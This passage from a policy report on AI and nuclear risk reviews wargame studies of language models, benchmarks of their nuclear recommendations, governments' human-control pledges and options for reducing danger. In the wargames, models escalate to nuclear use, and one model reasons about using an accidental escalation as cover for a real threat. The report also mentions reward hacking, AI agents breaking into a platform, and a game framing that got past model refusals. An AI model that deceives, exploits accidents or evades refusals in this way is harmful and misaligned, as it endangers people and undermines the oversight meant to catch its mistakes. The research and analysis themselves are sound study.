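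The two invented states were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had 347 but a much larger army. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Neither model could see the other's choice until both had moved.

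The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation. Each model has 14 results because its game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 (86%) | 9 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 (79%) | 4 (29%) | 1 (7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 (64%) | 5 (36%) | 2 (14%) |

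At least one side reached the level of tactical use, meaning a limited nuclear strike on a military target, in 95 per cent of games. This figure may slightly overstate how often strikes occurred, because it seems to include every action ranked above a limited strike, and two of those were threats to attack cities. Payne notes three occasions when a state made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

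Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, starting with a symbolic gesture of restraint, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

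### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In nine of the games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns at most. The other 12 games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at that point would win.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
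| Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Median of its highest action in each game (scale up to 1,000) | 175 | 900 |

On Payne's scale, 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 falls between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning before doing so. In one game, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats, and predicted an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

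Accidents that Payne had built into the simulation then turned those strikes into all-out nuclear war. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way. Gemini's one all-out war was deliberate and came on the fourth turn of a game in which both sides expected a first strike.

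Accidents on this scale make the games far more dangerous than a real crisis should be. If each nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident, a state that takes ten such actions has a 65 per cent chance of at least one. The frequency of all-out war in the games is therefore no guide to its likelihood in reality. The more informative result is that the models sometimes tried to exploit accidents. In one case, Claude reasoned that its opponent might mistake an accidental escalation for a deliberate strategy, which would provide cover for a real nuclear threat.

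The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action usually gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the rules didn't require a model to weigh millions of deaths against its gains. The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In another, they read that backing down would cause allies to defect. Given these instructions, it is less surprising that no model conceded anything.

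The same problem makes it hard to say how much of GPT-5.2's change came from the deadline. Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, and some of them also threatened the state's survival. The best evidence that time mattered comes from a contest over mineral deposits that didn't threaten either state's existence. GPT-5.2 played that contest twice, and it used nuclear weapons and won both times. But the contest also gave everything to whoever was ahead at the deadline, so a model that was behind had little to lose.

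Payne takes the result as a reason to test models under several kinds of time pressure, because a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be in another. That is good advice even if the cause of the result is uncertain. But developers have since replaced all three models, and a test of GPT-5.2 can't show how its successors would behave.

### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler approach that didn't reward escalation. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend an action from a short list, and varied which real country the model was advising. They asked every question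 five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, did so least often, and GLM, from another Chinese developer, did so most often. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

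This looks very different from Payne's games, partly because the two studies counted different things. Payne counted games in which a model escalated at least once, and his games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that chose nuclear use on only 2 per cent of turns would choose it at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules, his instructions and the way two models can push each other to escalate over many turns. A benchmark of single questions can't detect this mutual escalation, which may matter most when automated systems face each other.

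The models' answers were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness, and less randomness might have made the answers more consistent. But a more consistent model is not necessarily more restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer in all five runs to 72 per cent of the questions, more than any other model, and it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

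The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on the wording of the prompt. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most eight percentage points, and had a significant effect on only three models. Some differences between countries may be reasonable, since nuclear doctrines differ. In a small sample of longer answers, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

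A model that is cautious in a crisis may not be cooperative elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. The arms control scenarios only let models choose between cooperating and not cooperating. In a small follow-up test that also let them reject both options, they often did, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Some of the apparent hostility to arms control therefore came from limiting the models to two options.

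The language of a question can change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game for nine models in which only one of two invented states has nuclear weapons, and using them wins outright. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The study presented the decision as an academic game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons. This framing removed one of the safeguards that a real user might encounter.

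No state is known to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, so the likelier risk is that an official asks a language model for advice during a crisis. If he asks once, he may not realise that the same question could have produced a different answer. If he asks several times, he can pick the answer he already preferred. Officials can also choose among human advisers who disagree. Jensen and colleagues didn't put their questions to human experts, so nobody can yet say whether the models are less consistent than the people they would be advising.

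## What do the promises of human control cover?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep people in control, though none of the promises is a treaty. Some promises cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the information that leads to the decision and the steps that carry it out. An official could probably ask a language model for advice in a crisis and pass that advice to a president, who then decides, without breaking any of these promises.

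### The wording

In a joint paper to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which collects the pledges. "Informing" covers at least some of the sensing, warning and advice that come before a decision, and "executing" covers sending and carrying out the order.

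President Biden and President Xi agreed on much less in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A machine could detect an attack, classify it as real and recommend a response without contradicting that statement. The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Information and advice | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Carrying out the order |
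| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | "Critical" actions | Yes | "Critical" actions |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| US defence act for 2025 | No | Assumes the president decides | Yes |
| China, November 2025 | No | Humans take "ultimate responsibility" | Weapons under human control |
| India, February 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| United States, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
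| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | Humans play "a decisive role" | Unclear |
| Pakistan's own statement | No | Yes | No |

The Trump administration repeated the American promise in its May 2026 report to the treaty's members, but changed the wording. It promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", and left out the phrase about critical actions. The promise may now be wider, since it no longer depends on which actions count as critical, but it may also be weaker, because one person somewhere in the process might satisfy it. France's 2026 report refers to the 2022 paper. Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI in its strategic systems, which still allows it to use AI extensively.

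China's statement, in its November 2025 white paper on arms control, applies to "all relevant weapons systems" and doesn't single out nuclear ones. India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Pakistan has said it supports meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use, and urged all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse the principle. The Non-Proliferation Treaty uses that term only for the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, which do not include Pakistan, so that part of Pakistan's statement was addressed to other states.

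Russia's report adds that its highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight. But a person can play a decisive role in a process that machines otherwise run. Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's missile forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because the armed forces had not yet fully studied the technology. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), quotes him as evidence that Russia treats nuclear weapons with special care. That seems fair, but he was judging the technology as it stood then, and AI has improved a great deal since.

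The US defence authorisation act for 2025 is the only text in the table with the force of law. In it, Congress declared that AI must not compromise the principle that carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use takes "positive human actions". That principle covers the last steps of the process but not the warnings and advice that come before them. The provision is also a statement of policy, which Congress could change in any later act. The other texts are working papers, reports, speeches and summit statements, which a government could abandon without breaking any law.

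### What the words leave open

Su and colleagues point out that governments have not said which actions are "critical", and that "human control" could mean a person in the loop in one country and a person on the loop in another. If warning software discards faint missile tracks before any officer sees them, a government could, under the 2022 wording, call this routine filtering and treat the officer's later look at the screen as the critical action. A critic could use the same wording to argue that the filtering is critical, because nobody can question a track that never appears.

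India's promise is similarly ambiguous. Only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use, but an executive council supplies it with information, and a cabinet committee reviews targeting strategy and the procedures for each stage of alert. The phrase "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" might cover only the political council's decision, or the work of the other two bodies as well.

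None of the texts specifies when the person has to decide. Perimeter, for example, probably left the final choice to officers in a bunker. The Biden-Xi wording would probably permit that, but the 2022 wording might not, because machines would have carried out most of the decision. The fully automatic mode that the Soviet Union considered and rejected seems to clearly violate both, yet a government could argue that its leader made the decision when he switched the system on. The proposal for an American dead hand relies on the same idea, since the president would choose the responses in advance.

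The promises also cover only a state's own nuclear weapons. For conventional weapons, US policy sets a lower standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous attack that destroyed a rival's warning radars could start a nuclear crisis without breaking any of these promises.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has asked for more than any nuclear-armed state has promised. In December 2025 it passed Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines stating that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear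 use by themselves. The dangers it lists include automation bias and less time to respond.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, found that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan presumably abstained.

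States seem inconsistent when they promise human control and then vote against a resolution calling for it, particularly one that cites American, British and French promises. One possible reason is that the resolution demands oversight of the whole system, including radar networks and communications links, where machines already do much of the work. That demand could lead to questions about software that governments want to keep secret.

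The United States also objects to global rules on AI in general. In November 2025 it voted against a broader resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one a year earlier. It said the text might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The committee approved the resolution by 166 votes to 5, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voting against it.

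On 4 December 2026 the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, as 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports. The nuclear powers did not attend the conference, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

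While seeking support for a Political Declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, the United States left out a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons after officials from some states without nuclear weapons questioned it. According to Su and colleagues, these officials privately worried that requiring a human decision to use nuclear weapons would make such a decision seem legitimate. The "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea does include the sentence, repeating the 2022 wording almost exactly. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan all endorsed the Blueprint, so Pakistan has accepted the broad promise there, though its own statement to the UN covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

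### Washington and Shenzhen

The Arms Control Association wrote in July 2026 that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice. Two months later the United States and China agreed to talk about AI, though not specifically about nuclear weapons.

Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng. The American side proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. After the summit the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that neither measure includes a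 way to enforce or verify it. The Chinese statement added that AI "must be kept under human control". This phrase covers far more than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, but it is less clear what it commits China to do.

China and the US also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum may matter more in a nuclear crisis than the AI channel, because officers who see an alarming radar track need to ask the other side what it is, whether or not AI was involved.

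Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up their public positions. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached a much more ambitious agreement on human involvement in military AI decisions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the agreement in several ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

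The first of these commitments would apply to every drone that picks its own target, while the last would let a general order an offensive and leave each later choice to machines. Either would go beyond the 2024 statement by covering conventional war, where most military AI is used.

But there is little evidence of what the leaders agreed. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement on military decisions. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should always keep AI under human control, much as it had said in September. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. Bessent had just returned from the trip and called the agreement one of its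 major achievements, so he had a reason to describe it generously, though he may still have reported a real conversation accurately. For now, the 2024 sentence is the firmest agreement between the two governments on AI and nuclear weapons.

### How much does the person in the loop decide?

Even if every government kept its promise and a person made every decision to use nuclear weapons, the promise would protect against a machine's mistakes only when that person could recognise them and had the time and information to act on any doubts.

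Automation bias makes false alarms harder to recognise. If warning software raised 100 false alarms, an officer weighing the evidence independently might reject 95. If deference to the software reduced that number to 70, the officer would accept 30 false alarms instead of five, despite having the same authority in both cases.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested who is prone to automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first judgment, saw advice from a human or an AI, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's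 general trust in AI, and how competent the adviser was said to be.

If the same is true in government, a little familiarity with AI may be worse than none. That is worrying because many senior officials now use chatbots and few have studied how they fail. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft. An officer who has trained on one warning system for years might be more sceptical, or might have come to believe after thousands of quiet shifts that the system is always right. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people followed a reliable aid even when better indicators contradicted it, which suggests that the second possibility is real.

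A leader can also make a poor decision without trusting the machine too much. Suppose a crisis produces 20 reports, of which eight point to an attack and 12 to a military exercise. Software that selects the five most urgent reports for the president might choose only ones that point to an attack. A random selection would do so only about once in 277 times. A president who didn't know how the software had chosen could reasonably treat the five reports as overwhelming evidence of an attack, even though every report was accurate and most of the 20 pointed to an exercise. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) quotes Shanahan's warning that combining many sources with AI may give leaders "false confidence" in what they see.

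The list of options can also narrow the choice. If planning software offers three strikes of different sizes, the president can choose freely among them without ever considering whether to wait. To reject all three, he would have to think of an alternative that nobody has prepared.

Time pressure makes both problems worse. If it takes a minute to summarise the situation and a minute to explain each of three options, a president with 14 minutes has ten left for questions, and one with four minutes has none. The second president could not find out about the 12 missing reports or ask why waiting was not on the list. He would still be in the loop, which would fully satisfy the Biden-Xi wording.

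Governments have already discussed what human control of autonomous conventional weapons requires. A 2024 UN report that Su and colleagues summarise lists several conditions, including that people have enough information about the system and the situation, and can exercise judgment, change the mission, and interrupt or deactivate the system. The president with four minutes to decide doesn't have enough information, and he can't stop the missiles after they launch.

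Much of this was true before AI. Human staff have always chosen which reports a president sees, officers wrote the options in the Black Book, and the deadline is short because missiles are fast. These limits on human decisions are therefore not in themselves an argument against AI, and good software could find the missing reports faster than any staff. But a president can ask an adviser why he left something out, and an adviser who has doubts can raise them without being asked. Current software can also give a reason for its selection, but that may not be the real reason.

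### The case for a narrow promise

Critics say the promises do little. The Arms Control Association calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". Some of the experts that Su and colleagues cite think that without benchmarks and rules, the principle offers only "an illusion of safety". This could do harm if a government believed it had dealt with the risks of AI in warning and advice when it had only ruled out automated launch.

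The best argument for a narrow promise, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons, is that automated launch is worth ruling out by itself. People sometimes catch false alarms, as Petrov did, and a machine that launched without them would remove that chance. A narrow promise is also easier to agree on. Russia objects to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. Washington and Beijing have affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is hard to imagine them agreeing on which parts of a radar network count as "informing" that decision. Governments could also interpret a broad promise so loosely that it would be worth less than a narrow one they kept.

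Events since 2022 give some support to this view. That year, Britain urged other nuclear-armed states to follow its example. In October 2025, Su and colleagues still listed Russia and India among the states without a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons, but both made statements in 2026. The American promise also survived a change of president. The Trump administration repeated it four months after Hegseth ordered the armed forces to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. The administration was eager to remove obstacles to AI and could have quietly dropped the promise, so its decision to keep it suggests that the limit has some support inside the government.

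But the promises should not reassure a rival very much. Most leaders probably don't want to give up the decision anyway, so the promise barely restricts them, and an aggressive state would make it as readily as a peaceful one. A government that thought its rival was 75 per cent likely to be peaceful before the promise would have little reason to raise that estimate afterwards.

How much a promise of human control can restrain a leader depends on why he might want an automated system. To coerce a rival with one, he would have to announce it, publicly breaking his promise and losing some standing with every government that had relied on it. If he wanted only to guarantee retaliation after his death, he could build the system in secret, and other governments might not find out until it fired.

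## What can one state do alone to lower the danger?

Promises of human control don't remove the fears that might make a leader want a faster or more automatic response. A government can try to reduce those fears without waiting for a rival to agree, but some measures that would reassure its own leaders would alarm the rival's.

### Staying ahead in AI

Many American officials would rather rely on a technical lead. If the United States had the best AI, a rival would be less likely to surprise it with a new weapon and might hesitate to challenge it.

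A lead might also give a state time to be cautious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to get far enough ahead to "cash in" part of its lead on safety work, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength, as he wrote in a 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss. But a game-theory model from RAND suggests that countries will keep an incentive to speed up until they have some way to coordinate, so a state that slowed down alone might fall behind.

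A government that leads in AI can safely use its lead for extra safety work only if it knows how large the lead is. If it thinks it is six months ahead but could be wrong by three months either way, it can spend only three months on that work before it risks being overtaken. It could lose even those three months if a rival stole its model. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, judged in April 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

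In the Perry World House volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a less familiar argument for developing AGI quickly. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when nobody can tell what a rival's systems can do. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply unsure of each other. Reaching AGI sooner, she argues, would leave less time for miscalculation. AGI could then help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a move such as a blockade, or where a crisis might escalate.

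Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to see the progress. They would need signs such as published test results and the amount of computing power in use, though not the code itself. She admits that a state could lose by opening up while its rival stayed secretive. Racing tends to make governments more secretive, so speed would probably undermine the openness she relies on. The missile gap also supports openness more than speed, because satellite photographs settled it. Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it arrives within a decade, as many researchers now expect, the murky period will be short even if nobody hurries.

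Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that races could lose, start a war, or build something it can't control. Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. It also assumes that China would then accept American terms, or that the United States could disarm it without unacceptable harm.

The danger of losing control comes from the way developers train AI. They reward a system for results that stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Rendall and colleagues argue that some systems knowingly break rules to earn it, citing investigations of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. A government in a close race has less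 time to fix such problems and more reason to tolerate them.

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and that such systems could do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument before rejecting the case for a race. The argument may be a good reason to build capable AI, but not to build it before China does.

An American race to build superintelligence before China would also give China a reason to start racing, if it isn't already. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, thinks people and companies tied to the United States have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race. The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it believed that story, since it has let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

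*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the leading state could make preventive war less likely by showing that it would not use its AI to dominate others. Making a rival even modestly more confident of this might be enough to keep it from attacking. This is worth trying, but a state can't easily prove how it will behave once nobody can stop it.

A state that tries to keep pace with its rivals in AI is less provocative than one that tries to pull ahead. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends that the United States invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, while promising not to attack China's AI programme. This policy would give Americans much of the protection they want from a lead, but Chinese planners might still struggle to distinguish it from a bid for dominance. It also wouldn't directly help missiles survive an attack or give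 leaders more time to decide.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to attack a rival's AI programme rather than let it become dominant. They propose using the threat of such attacks as a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

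Under the proposal, each state would tell its rivals in advance which AI activities it would not tolerate, and would spy on their projects. If a rival went ahead anyway, the state would start with covert operations to sabotage training runs, the long computations that produce a model. It could later escalate to physical attacks on data centres. The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next.

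Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such projects are easy targets. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat to build underground easily, and security at most AI companies is lax. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to intervene.

The threat of sabotage works only if complying is better than defying it. Critics at RAND object that it may not be. Suppose a programme is worth 100 to its owner and sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it. Stopping voluntarily leaves the owner with nothing, while carrying on leaves 20 on average, so the owner carries on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state can limit the threat to the riskiest methods. If the owner could keep 60 of the 100 by leaving people in charge of the research, complying would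 be better than carrying on for an average of 20.

But then the saboteur has to distinguish permitted research from forbidden research, and the same chips and buildings can serve both. AI already does much of the engineering at AI companies, so full automation may arrive gradually. Wildeford and Delaney point out that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile launch. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects mainly that a rival's progress is hard to observe. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

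That example also counts against the proposal, because a state that sabotaged an American AI project might provoke nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for such retaliation against a damaging enough cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, and the Americans, knowing this, might ignore the threat of sabotage.

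Sabotage could also disrupt systems other than its target. The Pentagon's cloud computing and command networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). An operation meant to stop an AI training run might disrupt military communications, and the victim could mistake the disruption for the start of a larger attack.

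The Iranian attacks are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict. They knocked some computing offline, but much kept running because cloud companies copy data and spread work across several sites, as The Strategist's *Cloud to ground* explains. Training a large model is usually more concentrated than ordinary cloud work, so it may be easier to interrupt. Neither Iran nor the two Gulf states has nuclear weapons, so the strikes are weak evidence of what would happen between nuclear powers.

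Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument is that states will be tempted to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whether or not anyone writes rules for it, so agreed warnings and gradual steps would be better than panic. This is a good reason to discuss red lines, but a weaker reason to rely on the threat of sabotage. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and argues that the proposal reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation. Deterrence by sabotage requires each side to remain vulnerable to a first strike. Its supporters even advise against some ways of protecting data centres, because rivals might see them as preparation for a bid for dominance.

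Mazarr would rather make AI infrastructure hard to disable by dispersing it and adding backups. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend that a state build resilience without trying to win or slow the race. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that the United States should commit to specific responses to theft or sabotage, such as economic sanctions. These measures cost money and may slow research a little, but they give nobody a reason to attack early. Rivals are more likely to misread them if a state carries them out in secret.

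### Forces and command links that survive

A state can reduce nuclear danger by protecting its ability to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how this affects a rival's decision to attack. In the formula, π is the chance that a first strike disarms the victim completely, *D* is the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and *I* is the loss the attacker takes just by making the attempt. Attacking is better than doing nothing only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π. The table uses invented values of 100 for *D* and 1 for *I*.

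| Chance that the strike disarms the victim | Prize needed to justify it |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 2 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 10% | 910 |

If better protection cuts the attacker's chance of success from 90 to 50 per cent, the gain from success has to be more than eight times as large to justify attacking. But the formula assumes that a state loses nothing by waiting. If leaders fear an attack so much that they put the loss from waiting at 50 units, the gain needed at even odds falls from 102 units to 2. Survivable forces therefore have to make both sides feel able to wait.

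Measures that protect nuclear weapons from attack are expensive, and a rival can mistake some of them for a buildup. A new submarine hides its missiles well, but those missiles may also be accurate enough to destroy the rival's silos. Quieter submarine engines, decoys and more places to disperse mobile launchers protect existing weapons without adding warheads, so they should cause less alarm. They could still worry a rival that had counted on finding those weapons in a war.

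Command links are probably the best purchase for a state acting alone. Fearon recommends investing in redundant communications and secure control systems even with current technology. A spare radio network or mobile command post can't destroy anyone's missiles, and it would make leaders less afraid of being cut off, which weakens the case for pre-delegation or automated launch. But it also gives hackers another system to attack, and a suspicious rival might conclude that a government building more bunkers was preparing to fight a nuclear war.

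### Giving up the need to launch quickly

Extra time helps only if war plans let leaders use it. A state with survivable forces could stop relying on launch on warning by removing the option from its plans or by training leaders and officers to expect to wait for confirmed explosions. In the earlier time budget, the leader had 14 minutes to decide during a 30-minute missile flight, but a leader who didn't have to launch before impact could take hours.

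A state that waits out an attack instead of launching on warning would probably lose its missiles in silos. Suppose it has 400 warheads in silos and 600 on submarines at sea. An attack might leave it with only the 600, which should still be enough to deter almost anyone. A state whose submarines are few or noisy would give up much more by waiting. China, which has built 320 silos and seems to be moving towards launching on warning, might find the change harder to accept than the United States would.

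One state's restraint can make both sides safer. In the earlier example of reciprocal fear, each side started with a 1 per cent chance of attacking by mistake and added nine-tenths of a point for every point of risk it saw in the other, so both ended up at 10 per cent. The table shows what happens if one state reacts less strongly, adding only a tenth of a point for every point it sees, while its rival reacts as before.

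| | Calmer state's risk | Rival's risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side changes | 10% | 10% |
| One side changes, and the rival believes it | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| One side changes, and the rival doesn't believe it | 2% | 10% |

A state that decides to wait longer before launching nuclear weapons is much less likely to start a war by mistake, even if its rival doesn't believe the change. Most of the benefit on the rival's side depends on its believing this, but it can't see how long a president intends to wait. Taking warheads off silo missiles would be more visible. But putting them back during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack, so leaders might feel pressure to do it early.

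As its defenders argue, launch on warning discourages an attack on the silos, because the attacker can't be sure the missiles will still be there. That is a reason to improve submarines and command links before changing the launch plans. Rivals are unlikely to mistake the change for a buildup, though an aggressive one might see it as weakness.

### Separating nuclear from conventional networks

If the same satellite warns of nuclear attack and guides conventional missiles, an enemy in a conventional war has a good reason to destroy it. Separate systems would let the enemy attack the one that guides missiles without disabling the one that warns of nuclear attack. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, treats this entanglement as one of the main ways AI could raise nuclear risks. It recommends investing in cyber and space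 defences, partly to make such systems less attractive targets.

A second set of satellites, radars and links would be expensive, and separation also has strategic drawbacks. An enemy may leave a shared satellite alone because it fears a nuclear response, and might feel freer to destroy one with only a conventional role. A state that wants its nuclear satellites left alone also has to tell the enemy which ones they are, which would help anyone planning a disarming strike. New warning satellites could look like part of a buildup, though they would be less worrying than new missiles.

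Separate hardware wouldn't be enough if both networks used the same software or intelligence summaries. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) warned that the greatest AI risks may come from systems that speed up decisions and shape what commanders believe, rather than from AI authority over the weapons. Many of those systems belong to conventional forces. A cheaper first step would be to adopt the disclosure rule he wants for AI-assisted assessments and keep the original evidence attached to them.

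### Testing warning software

Ordinary trials can't prove that warning software is safe. To be 95 per cent sure that a program raises a false alarm less than once in 10,000 days, an air force would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Testing the program on recorded data would be faster, but the recordings cover only events that sensors have already detected.

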